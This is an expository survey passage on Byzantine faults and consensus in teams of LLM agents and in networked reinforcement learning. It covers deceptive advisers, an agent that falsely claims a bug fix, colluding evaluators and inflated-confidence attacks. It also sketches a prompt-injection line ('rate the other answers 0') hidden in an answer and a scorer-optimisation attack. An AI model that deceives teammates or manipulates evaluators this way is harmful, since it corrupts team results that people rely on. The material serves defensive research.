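As with the choice between *restart*, *roll back* and *wait*, if every agent proposes a different number, the one the team adopts may have come only from the Byzantine agent. York University's *Exercise #6* (2008) asks students to prove a smaller case, that thirteen agents cannot tolerate three Byzantine members when there are five possible values. The exercise also notes that with two values, the condition is equivalent to strong validity.

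However, the bound explains little of what happened in the experiment. It does not apply to the runs without Byzantine agents, where f is zero. With one Byzantine agent among nine, a team could pick a member at random before the game and adopt its first proposal. The result would be valid in at least eight runs out of nine on average, and the team would never time out.

When agents must agree on a number, a designer can choose a condition that small teams can meet. In *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity*, Stolz and Wattenhofer require the decision to be close to the median of the correct agents' starting values. How close depends on how many faults the algorithm must tolerate, but the decision always lies within the range of those values. Their algorithm needs only 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so a team of four can tolerate one.

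### Do stronger models agree more often?

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are small models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with much larger ones. The closest tests give agents simpler choices and include no Byzantine agents.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coordination problems, includes one in which the agents must all answer 0 or all answer 1. They can message only their neighbours, for slightly more than twice as many rounds as a message needs to cross the network. In teams of four to sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Llama 4 Scout succeeded 67% of the time. But the agents had no starting values, so a team whose members all answered 1 by default would get a perfect score without communicating.

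Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time on this problem in the small teams, but with 100 agents it scored close to zero on all five AgentsNet problems. Transcripts show agents settling on a strategy too late to carry it out, or following one without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what neighbours told them, even when it was wrong, and a Byzantine neighbour could exploit this.

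*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that each model has its own critical group size, beyond which coordination does not emerge. In groups of 50, some models reached full coordination in all 20 simulations and others never did.

In a more recent test, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents with competing incentives had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the whole network settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if it settled on the other, and nothing if there was no agreement. In most games, half the agents preferred each colour. GPT-5.6 Sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. Agents using six open models agreed in 165 of 2,160, though some of those games were played under other conditions. In earlier studies, people playing similar games agreed between 18% and 95% of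 the time, depending on the set-up.

Success varied widely among the open models. When each message went to the whole network, teams of Qwen 2.5 3B agreed in all 30 games and Mistral Large in 28, but the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 sent no messages and never agreed. When Jones and colleagues also let Mistral Large agents send private messages to individual neighbours, the number of successful games fell from 28 to 13.

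GPT-5.6 Sol did well largely because its agents gave up their preferred colour when most of their neighbours had chosen the other. They also told their neighbours about agents further away. But following the majority can fail when the network consists of tight groups. Jones and colleagues tested a network of nine groups of four agents, each group joined to the next by a single link. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reached agreement there in 18 of 30 games with messages, and in none without them. At least two members of each group had no links outside it, so once a group was all red, those members saw only red, whatever the rest of the network did. The trimming rule produced a similar standoff between two groups, even though all the agents followed it correctly.

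Prompt wording can also divide a team. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) told agents which model family they belonged to, sometimes falsely, and had them elect a leader. In one transcript, an agent switched its support to a candidate labeled GPT and mentioned being a "fellow Gpt agent". In Jones and colleagues' games, however, telling agents that the other players were human made no significant difference overall.

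### Filtering what each model reads

Anand and Pappas used part of a classical algorithm, the MSR filter, to screen the proposals that agents received from one another. Before each model made its next proposal, ordinary software applied the filter's trimming step to the last round's proposals and passed on the rest. The full algorithm would then average the remaining numbers, but here the model read them and could propose any number.

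The fifteen honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model than those in the first experiment. They also had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but they saw only the numbers from the previous round, without explanations, and the game always ran for a fixed number of rounds. Each Byzantine agent had instructions to pull the others towards either the top or the bottom of the range.

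Fifteen honest agents and up to seven Byzantine ones satisfy the 3f + 1 condition, so a classical algorithm could guarantee agreement. Without the filter, the models often failed to reach agreement when only two agents were Byzantine, but with it they agreed in about 100% of the 30 trials for each number of Byzantine agents.

Anand and Pappas checked whether *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, could explain the failures. The table gives the share of runs that ended in agreement, with ten runs per cell.

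| Temperature | No Byzantine agents, no filter | Two, no filter | Two, with filter | Four, no filter | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten trials are too few to compare individual cells. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate of up to about 10%. The overall difference between filtered and unfiltered teams is still too large to be due to chance.

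Longer runs did not consistently help the unfiltered teams. With two Byzantine agents, they agreed in 40% of 10-round runs, 70% of 20-round runs and 20% of 30-round runs. With six, they never agreed at any length.

A designer rarely knows how many Byzantine agents there are, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter configured for six when the true number was zero, two or four. Teams with the filter agreed in every run, while teams without it agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively.

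The result with no Byzantine agents suggests that the filter helps agents agree even when there are no lies to remove. Trimming six numbers from each end of a list of fifteen leaves the middle three, and small models can agree more easily when each sees three similar numbers instead of fifteen scattered ones. The filter may therefore account for most of the agreement. A comparison with teams in which code took the median would show whether the model contributes anything. In this fully connected network, every agent would compute the same median from the same list, so those teams would agree after one round in every run.

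The filter helped less in a network where each agent heard only some of the others. That network met Vaidya and colleagues' condition for up to four Byzantine agents. Within that limit, agents usually agreed without the filter, so it added little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the dense network's robustness, but unfiltered agents often failed to agree in the fully connected network, which is denser still. Agents in the partly connected network received fewer proposals, which may have been easier for the models to handle, though the experiment did not test this.

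"Valid consensus" also has a weaker meaning here than in the first experiment, because Anand and Pappas require only that the honest agents' final numbers be identical. If the Byzantine agents had persuaded the honest agents to choose 49, the run would have counted as a success. The Byzantine agents also did not know about the filter, so they had no reason to evade it.

### What the filter guarantees

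With at most f Byzantine agents, every number that gets through the filter lies within the range of the honest agents' current numbers. The classical proof covers this step because ordinary code carries it out. The proof does not cover what the model does next; for example, a model that reads 20, 21 and 22 can still answer 50.

A designer could extend the guarantee by having the software reject any answer outside the range of the filtered list. The honest agents' numbers would then stay within their starting range, however badly the models reasoned. But the agents might still never agree. Suppose f is 4, and eight honest agents hold 20 while seven hold 30. Even after filtering, at least four 20s and three 30s remain on the list, so both numbers are allowed, and the models could keep switching between them.

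To guarantee convergence, the software must also calculate each new number, for example by averaging. The classical theorem then applies in full, and the model supplies only its starting number. The theorem guarantees that the numbers will be close, but they may still differ after rounding. Two agents at 15.4 and 15.6 would report 15 and 16. This cannot happen if every agent averages the same list, but it can in a sparse network or when Byzantine agents equivocate.

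This arrangement suits teams that estimate a quantity, such as a delivery time, a price or a safe temperature, provided that any value between the honest agents' estimates is acceptable. It does not suit decisions where the numbers are only labels. If some honest agents propose restarting server 2 and others server 9, averaging could restart server 5, which may be working perfectly. Such a choice needs a vote, and if the team must pick an option that an honest agent proposed, Neiger's bound applies. With ten servers to choose from, tolerating one Byzantine agent requires at least eleven members, even in a synchronous network.

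## Faulty and malicious members in language-model teams

A team that only has to agree on a number succeeds once its members choose the same number, but most teams of language models answer questions, write code or review documents, and they fail if they agree on a wrong answer. A faulty or malicious member can therefore do damage without preventing agreement. In a debate it can persuade the others to abandon a right answer, and in a chain the next member starts from its mistake. If one agent writes the final answer from the others' contributions, the bad member needs to mislead only that agent.

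### Failures without an attacker

Many failures involve no attacker. Cemri and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of them called MAST. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 failure modes, which fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts developed the taxonomy by reading recorded runs, and a language model then applied the labels at scale.

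*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the failure modes, several of which correspond to classical fault classes. Withholding information is an omission fault, and stopping before the task is finished resembles a crash. An agent that approves a wrong result after checking it has an epistemic fault. An agent that ignores its assigned role has left the protocol, so it counts as Byzantine in the classical theory even though nobody attacked it. Patel and colleagues report that Cemri and colleagues do not expect better models alone to remove these failures, because a badly organised group fails even when its members are capable.

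*MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of AgentVerse, a system that recruits agents for each task, when it ran on the model Qwen-2.5-14B. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the failures were format errors, in which the team never produced a final answer because a model had not followed the required format. Ordinary code can detect these errors, but it cannot detect the kind of failure described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where peer critique led a team to drop a correct minority view.

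Waiting for faults to occur is slow, so researchers also inject them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists several fault-injection tools, including MAS-FIRE, whose fault taxonomy covers messages between agents.

### One faulty member in a chain, a group or a hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, injected errors into six existing systems of two to five agents. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, translating, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The systems had three kinds of structure. In a *linear* team, work passes one way from agent to agent. In a *flat* team, all the agents talk to one another. A *hierarchical* team adds an agent above the others, such as a judge that listens to two debaters.

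Huang and colleagues made one agent at a time faulty without telling the others. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make errors that are hard to notice. The other intercepted its messages and corrupted about a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. (The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.) The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller losses to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer and so has a better chance of recovering from one member's error.

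The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of hierarchies. The faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the judge. The linear and flat groups also each include a system that only writes code, the task on which faults did the most harm, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. In a separate test on one linear and one flat system, Huang and colleagues found that corrupting the agents that assign work did more harm than corrupting the agents that carry it out.

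Instructions to make hidden errors reduced team performance by 11.4% when every agent ran on GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% when every agent ran on GPT-4o, which followed the harmful instructions more reliably. Even a simple lie could work. In one recorded case, an agent pointed out a bug in a program, and the faulty agent returned the code with the bug still there and a comment claiming to have fixed it. The first agent then approved the code.

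Adding an obvious error sometimes helped the team. When the researchers added a glaring mistake to a program that already contained a subtle one, another agent demanded a correction, and the rewrite fixed both.

In a debate, a liar's influence depends on how many members it converts. Suppose four of five agents have the right answer and the fifth is a liar. The liar loses a vote by four to one, but wins by three to two if it first converts two members in a debate. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), who put an adversary into debates on general, medical and legal questions and found that its skill at persuasion was crucial. Recording the votes before the debate would limit the liar to one vote, but the team would lose any corrections the debate might have produced.

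Huang and colleagues tried two repairs. The *Challenger* adds a line to every agent's instructions letting it dispute what it receives, and the *Inspector* is an extra agent that intercepts and corrects every message. In a linear coding team, accuracy was 76.2% without faults and 43.3% with a faulty coder. With both repairs it rose to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. But the Inspector can rewrite every message, and nobody tested a team with a faulty Inspector.

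### One liar among an aggregator's advisers

In a *mixture of agents*, models work in layers. Three *proposers* each answer the question, three more agents read those answers and write improved ones, and an *aggregator* reads the improved answers and writes the final one. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested what happens when some of the six agents before the aggregator lie.

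One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The advisers had the passage, and the truthful ones also had the right answer, which they had to argue for without stating it outright. The aggregator did not have the passage, so it depended entirely on its advisers. Wolf and colleagues used two kinds of deceptive agent. A *promoter* receives a wrong answer in place of the right one and argues for it in good faith. An *opposer* also argues against the right answer and may invent evidence.

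The table gives the aggregator's accuracy when it ran on Llama-3.1-70B and every adviser had the full passage. Without advisers, it scored 46.2%.

| Deceptive advisers, out of six | Accuracy with promoters | Accuracy with opposers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 27.2% | 8.2% |

One member that was sincerely wrong did almost no harm, while one that tried to mislead lowered performance by about ten points. With three opposers, the aggregator did worse than if it had guessed without advice.

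The damage was greater when each adviser saw a different part of the passage. With a different model, Mixtral, as the aggregator, accuracy was 92.8% with truthful advisers and 44.3% with one opposer in the second layer. Removing that agent's contribution, along with its part of the passage, raised accuracy by about 45 points. A crash would therefore have lowered accuracy only slightly, and nearly all the harm came from the false content.

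One bad adviser in six is well below the one-third limit for Byzantine consensus, but the team ran no protocol that tolerates faulty members. Two of the three agents in the second layer had the right answer, so even a simple majority vote, counted by ordinary code, would have produced it despite the one opposing agent.

Wolf and colleagues tried several defences against a single opposer. Their paper's title refers to the Doge of Venice, whose election alternated votes with the drawing of lots, and one defence has a similar design. The aggregator answers once for each non-empty subset of its three references, and the majority answer wins. This raised accuracy only to 61%. The opposer's text is in four of the seven subsets, so most of the votes are based partly on its false text.

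*Randomised smoothing*, a method developed for image classifiers, also takes a majority over random variations of the input. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and small changes to the original provably cannot change the majority label. This does not cover a lying agent, which can replace its whole message, but deleting whole messages can give a similar guarantee. If the aggregator answers three times and sees a different adviser alone each time, one liar affects only one answer. The majority answer is then correct whenever the aggregator answers correctly from each of the other two advisers alone, which is difficult if each adviser holds only part of the passage.

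The best defence in the passage test reached 82%. It converts each reference into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the lists into two clusters and discards the references in the smaller cluster. With three references, the clusters have two members and one, so the method always discards a reference, even when all three are truthful. If two of the three contained similar lies, it would discard the truthful one.

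### Weighting votes by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim much greater tolerance for a method called CP-WBFT. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own. The team then selects the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. Zheng and colleagues report that the method works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, or 85.7%.

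The paper's Byzantine agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could. In one example, GPT-3.5 agents worked alongside one GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls honest. Each task had ten questions, chosen to separate the two models. Even so, in the fully connected team, 70% of the first answers to the mathematics questions were right. The strong model gave only one in seven of those answers, so the "Byzantine" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time.

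A team with exactly one correct member is also a strange test of consensus, because that member can satisfy agreement and validity by ignoring everyone else and keeping its own answer. The difficult classical cases have at least two correct members, which a lying member can cause to disagree.

A second version gets the confidence from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it answers and estimates whether the answer is right. With this version, the team chose the right answer on all ten chosen questions, although six of the seven first answers were wrong. But on a larger set of mathematics questions, the classifiers were right only about 85% of the time, so the perfect score probably overstates their accuracy. The classifiers also need access to the suspect agents' activations. A company that runs all the models has that access, but an attacker that runs its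 own agent can report any number.

If agents adopt whichever answer is reported with the highest confidence, one faulty or malicious agent can mislead the whole team. Suppose agents A and B have the right answer, with confidence 0.90 and 0.95, and agent C sends a wrong answer with confidence 1.0. A and B both adopt C's answer. Adding a hundred correct agents would not help unless they also claimed complete confidence.

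### Scoring the neighbours' answers

Lee and colleagues designed Self-Anchored Consensus to remove this weakness. It adapts the filter for extreme numbers to written answers:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer, with instructions to solve the problem independently first. It ignores any confidence the neighbour claims.
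4. Among the neighbours that scored lower than itself, it discards the f lowest.
5. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores. Its instructions are to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is right.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for six rounds. The filter removes nothing from the top of the list, because a high score is a reason to keep an answer. The network must also be (f + 1)-robust, so that filtering does not split the team into isolated groups.

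Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent. The proof works for an agent that is itself reliable, but a weak agent may keep answers it should discard. For example, if it scores its own answer 0.3, it keeps a liar's answer that it scored 0.4, even if it scored every reliable neighbour's answer 0.9. The scores are also useful only if they track the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that is confidently wrong may discard the right answers.

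In most tests, the team of seven had four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. In the last row of the table, it had four strong models and three adversaries. The adversaries claimed a confidence of 1.0, which affects only CP-WBFT. The network was fully connected. The last two columns show how often the majority of the non-adversarial agents was right.

| Questions | One strong agent before any messages | Majority with CP-WBFT | Majority with Self-Anchored Consensus |
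|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on common sense | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 100 in mathematics | 81% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics contest | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The scores of 83.3% and 16.7% on the common-sense questions correspond to 25 and 5 right answers out of 30. With so few questions, the true rates could be well above or below these, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

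Self-Anchored Consensus contains the damage, but the first column shows that it does not consistently beat asking one strong model once. It was ahead on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, level on common sense and behind on the other two sets, and with seven agents and six rounds it takes 91 model calls per question. On the last contest, the strong agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, solved every problem before they read any messages. Four of the seven agents therefore started with the right answer, and a plain majority vote would have scored 100%, but the team lost some of those answers during the discussion.

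### Leaders and evaluators

In other systems, the agents vote on one agent's proposal. In Trusted MultiLLMN, by Luo and colleagues (2025), a leader proposes an answer, and the others vote for it if they judge it better than their own. Votes are weighted by reputation, and the proposal needs more than two-thirds of the weight. The faulty members must therefore hold a limited share of the weight, however many of them there are. A member could still build up its reputation on easy questions, then lie on an important one with the weight it has gained.

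Jo and Park note that such a vote can also approve a mediocre answer. If seven agents vote by simple majority and the leader's answer is only the fourth best, the three agents with worse answers may support it, and with the leader's own vote it passes. Their alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer separately, and evaluators score every answer on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The answer whose scores have the highest geometric median wins.

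DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a simple majority. Jo and Park did not run the voting systems but assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win, which is the worst case for voting.

Another test, on a single question, added colluding evaluators to eight honest ones. The colluders gave full marks to a Byzantine worker and zero to everyone else. The system picked a correct answer with up to six colluders, but with seven, still a minority of the fifteen evaluators, it picked the Byzantine worker's answer. Colluders can change the result more easily when the honest evaluators disagree, as these did. In the original run, with eight honest evaluators and one colluder, a wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of two right ones at 80.4 and 55.6.

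### Tolerating more than a third

Neither result contradicts the theorem, although three adversaries out of seven and six colluders out of fourteen are both more than a third. Jo and Park assume signatures and a synchronous network, where the classical limit for consensus is one half. Lee and colleagues' teams did not need such a limit because their members could often check the answers.

The one-third limit applies when an agent has only messages to judge by. In the ring proof, B cannot tell whether A or C is lying, and the values do not help because either 0 or 1 could be the right decision. A mathematics problem is different because agents can check the answer. Suppose seven agents need two factors of 8,051 and six of them are liars. The seventh sends 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply them, so no one needs to know which sender to trust. The team agrees because the answer is right, and the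 number of liars matters only if they can keep the answer from reaching the others.

This works with any number of liars only if exactly one answer passes the check. If two schedules both satisfy the rules and the team must adopt the one that its correct members already prefer, checking cannot show which one that is. The team then faces the same problem as when choosing between *go* and *wait*, and the one-third limit for unsigned messages applies again.

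Language models also check imperfectly. Suppose an agent misjudges each answer 10% of the time, independently, and receives one right answer and six wrong ones. It will accept at least one wrong answer about 47% of the time. Liars can therefore succeed by sending more wrong answers, and the checker must be more accurate as these multiply. If the checker would have made the same mistake itself, even a single wrong answer may get through.

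When no member can check claims, extra members offer little protection against a convincing liar. Wolf and colleagues' aggregator could not check its advisers' claims because it could not see the passage. Giving it the passage would have solved this, but some questions have no passage to consult. Zheng and colleagues included questions that sound dangerous but are safe to answer, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Deciding whether to answer them is a matter of judgement, with no calculation to repeat. In the fully connected team, voting by stated confidence gave an acceptable result in only 30% of cases, although none of the agents was trying to deceive.

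### Attacks that nobody tried

The attackers in these experiments were fairly crude.

| Experiment | What the bad members did |
|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | Answered normally, using a weaker model |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Sent old answers to unrelated questions and claimed full confidence |
| DecentLLMs | Inserted advertisements, altered numbers, or gave extreme scores |
| Mixture of agents | Argued for a wrong answer, without adapting to the defence |

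Answers to unrelated questions and answers containing advertisements are easy to reject. The next test for the scoring methods should be a fluent solution to the actual question with one subtle mistake, since Huang and colleagues found that errors of meaning did more harm than errors of syntax. The reports of experiments on these defences don't mention a test of equivocation either, although Lee and colleagues include it in their definition of a Byzantine agent.

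An attacker could also target the scorer. Lee and colleagues' agents score all their neighbours' answers in a single prompt to save calls, so an instruction hidden in one answer, such as "rate the other answers 0", might change every score. The software takes the first number in the model's reply as the score and uses 0.5 if there is none. An attacker could thus get 0.5 by making the scorer reply without a number, which may be more than its answer deserved.

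In the most direct attack, an attacker with a copy of the scoring model can write a hundred wrong solutions, score them privately, and send the one with the highest score. This attack requires no hidden instructions.

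## Resilient averaging inside reinforcement-learning teams

The language models in those experiments were trained before they were put into teams. Other teams of agents run a consensus algorithm while they learn, and ordinary code does the averaging, so a filter can have a proven guarantee.

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents a reinforcement-learning method for teams without a central controller, such as networks of vehicles or sensors. Each agent sees the state of the environment and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The agents aim to maximize the team's average reward, which none of them can observe directly.

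Their method is a form of *actor–critic* learning, in which each agent learns two things. The *actor* is its policy. The *critic* estimates the value of a state, meaning the reward the team can expect from that point on. In the version that later papers use, future rewards count a little less for each step of delay, and after every step the agent computes an error:

error = reward + γ × value of new state − value of old state

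Here γ is the discount. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent valued its old state at 10, received a reward of 1 and values the new state at 8. The error is 1 + 7.2 − 10 = −1.8, so the old estimate was too high. In each step of training, every agent does the following:

1. It corrects its critic, using its own private reward.
2. It adjusts its policy, more slowly, towards actions that turned out better than expected.
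3. It sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours.
4. It replaces those parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

The averaging spreads information about everyone's rewards without revealing any one agent's rewards. In one version, the agents also share estimates of the team's average reward. Zhang and colleagues proved that the method converges when the estimates are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed features of the state. They also listed "robustness against malicious attacks" among its advantages, but the averaging step turned out to be easy to exploit.

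### One agent that skips a step

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied an adversary that follows the procedure except for step 4. It learns from its own reward and sends the same parameters to all its neighbours, but ignores the parameters it receives. They proved that with linear estimates, every other agent's critic converges to the adversary's. The other agents then improve their policies for the adversary's benefit. Since the adversary can make up its own reward, it can choose the goal that the team pursues.

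A simplified case with five agents shows why this happens. The adversary's reward is always 10 and everyone else's is 0, so the true average is 2. In each round, an agent moves its estimate a small fraction α of the way towards its own reward, then takes the plain average of all five estimates. If all five do this, they settle on 2. If the adversary instead keeps its estimate at 10, the other four settle on 10/(1 + 4α), which is 8.3 when α is 0.05 and 9.6 when α is 0.01. The private rewards affect the estimates in proportion to α, but the adversary's number has a weight of one fifth in every round. Learning algorithms reduce α over time so that the estimates can settle, and eventually only the adversary's number affects them.

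Figura and colleagues tested the attack on a six-by-six grid. Each of the five agents had a target cell, and its reward fell with its distance from that cell and with every collision. All five learned to reach their targets when there was no adversary, but when one agent was adversarial, only that agent reached its target. This makes sense because the other four had learned to value the adversary's reward, which hardly depends on where they stand.

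### Trimming the shared parameters

The obvious fix is to filter the parameters before averaging them. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) does this for *policy evaluation*, in which the agents estimate how good a fixed policy is. Each agent applies Vaidya and colleagues' trimming rule to each parameter separately, with q in place of f, and then adds the correction from its own reward.

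The proof needs q to be at least the number of Byzantine neighbours and less than a third of the number of correct neighbours. It also needs the network to stay connected enough that, if the Byzantine agents and any q further incoming links at each correct agent are removed, at least one remaining agent can still reach all the others. Under these conditions, the correct agents' parameters come together and end up near the solution the team would have found without an attack.

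The size of the error from the attack depends on how much the correct agents' rewards differ and on how many neighbours each agent can still listen to after trimming. The error disappears if the correct agents' rewards are all the same. In a fully connected team with two Byzantine members and q = 2, the factor for the number of remaining neighbours is 0.33 with eight correct agents and 0.02 with 98.

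In the tests, Byzantine agents reversed the signs of their parameters, sent only zeros or added random noise. Plain averaging failed when they reversed the signs, while trimming held up against all three attacks. One test used seven correct agents and two Byzantine ones in a fully connected network, with q = 2. Each correct agent had six correct neighbours, and the theorem requires q to be less than a third of that number, so this test fell just outside it. The condition may be stricter than necessary, though trimming's success against one kind of attack doesn't prove that.

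Some error is unavoidable, as it is in distributed optimisation. In *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm can always recover the exact average reward of the correct agents if even one member may be Byzantine. This holds even when all agents have direct links and there are at least 3f + 1 of them. At best, an algorithm can guarantee a weighted average in which up to f correct agents may get zero weight. For example, if only one correct agent is penalised for crossing a wet floor, the team's estimate may leave out that penalty.

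### Trimming one number instead of many

Trimming each parameter separately has another weakness. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states, which can be called quiet and busy. Agents A, B and C receive 1, 2 and 3 in the quiet state, and −3, −2 and −1 in the busy state. The agents describe the average reward with two parameters, a base and a change added only in the busy state. The correct values are 2 and −4. The Byzantine agent D always sends 5 and −10.

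Trimming removes D's base of 5, but it also removes the lowest correct base, so the average of the rest is too high. Trimming also removes D's change of −10 along with the highest correct change, so that average is too low. In the busy state the two errors partly cancel, and the agents' rewards there do little to correct them. If both states are equally common and each agent trims one value from each end of the four, the base settles at about 3.5 and the change at about −6. The team expects 3.5 in the quiet state, more than any correct agent ever receives there.

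The repair relies on the fact that all the agents use the same features. One learning step moves an agent's parameters only in the direction of the current state's features, and the distance depends on its error. An agent can therefore work backwards from a neighbour's parameters to estimate the neighbour's error:

e = φ · (w − v) / (α |φ|²)

Here φ is the list of features, w the neighbour's updated parameters, v the agent's own parameters before the update, and α the step size. The formula is exact once the agents hold the same parameters and approximate before that. The agent applies the W-MSR filter to these errors, averages what remains, and uses the result for its own update. D can still send any list of numbers, but it affects the outcome only through the one number that the formula extracts. In the example, the overestimate disappears. Unlike exact agreement on whole lists, this method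 doesn't require the network to have more links or more correct members as the number of parameters grows.

Figura and colleagues assume at most f Byzantine agents and a (2f + 1)-robust network. They prove that, with linear estimates, the correct agents reach consensus on the critic and the average reward, and that both end up in a bounded region around the right solution. The region shrinks to a single point if the correct agents all receive the same reward. The correct agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood of a local optimum if the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing.

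They then tested a version with neural networks on a similar grid with five agents. The table shows how the correct agents did.

| The possible adversary | Correct agents without trimming | Correct agents with f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Learns from its own reward and ignores its neighbours | Serve the adversary's goal | Near-optimal |
| Sends constant parameters | Do poorly | Near-optimal |
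| Sends estimates designed to make the others lower their own rewards | Lower their own rewards | Near-optimal |

The results average only five runs per scenario, and the theorem does not cover neural networks. In the neural-network version, the agents still trim most parameters one by one and use the extracted errors only for the last layer. The example with D shows how such trimming can go wrong, though it caused no visible trouble on the grid.

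Plain averaging is still in use. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents Zhang and colleagues' algorithm with the original consensus step, and *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) also combines critics by weighted averaging. Plain averaging is reasonable if one company runs all the agents and trusts them, but a single corrupted machine could still do what the adversary did on the grid.

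A team could also learn how much to trust each neighbour, for instance by giving less weight to those whose estimates have often been wrong. The proofs for trimming would not apply, because they depend on a fixed limit to what f neighbours can do. A Byzantine neighbour could also build up trust before it lies, as it could in a vote weighted by reputation.

### Good numbers and bad actions

The adversary on the grid could do little harm by moving, because an agent's movements affected the others only through collisions. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of the adversary's messages. In many tasks, an agent can do far more damage with its actions.

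Suppose four robots carry crates from a storeroom to a loading bay, which is 4 steps away through the door and 12 round the back. Robot D sends accurate estimates in every round of training but stands in the doorway, so the other three must take the longer route. The filter has no false estimates to remove, and discarding everything D sent would not unblock the door.

If D does this throughout training, the other three learn to go round the back. Figura and colleagues' theorem guarantees no more than this, since it concerns the best policy for the correct agents given what the Byzantine agents do. Hairi and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that Byzantine agents always follow the given policy and lie only in their messages.

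The outcome is worse if D behaves well during training and blocks the door afterwards. By then the other robots have learned to use the door and have stopped both learning and exchanging estimates, so there is nothing left to filter. The theorem covers only attacks during training.

The consensus guarantee relied on things that are missing once the robots act:

- **A chance to discard the bad input.** An agent can drop a suspicious number before averaging. When D moves into the doorway, the move takes effect at once, and the other robots have no step in which to reject it.
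- **A useful f.** With messages, a team can tolerate more Byzantine members by adding correct ones. One robot in the only doorway can hold up three robots or three hundred. A second door would help, so the number of bad actors that the team can tolerate depends on the building.
- **A rule that D has broken.** The averaging step says exactly what to send, but no such rule says where to stand.

Watching D would not quickly show whether it is misbehaving. The convergence proofs require every policy to give every action some chance of being chosen, so a correct robot can stand still at any step. If D stood in the doorway for an hour, that would be strong evidence of misbehavior only to someone who knew how often a correct robot would do so, and the agents do not know one another's policies. Figura and colleagues suggest that agents might identify an adversary by monitoring policies, but give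 no method.

Designers can use consensus again where the whole team takes a single action. If four agents control one thermostat, each can propose a temperature, and ordinary software can set it to the median of the proposals. Robots with separate bodies cannot combine their actions this way. The designer could instead give each robot a controller that the learned policy cannot override, with a rule such as "leave the doorway within ten steps". Code can then check one part of good behaviour, though D could still obey the rule by leaving the doorway every ninth step and returning immediately.
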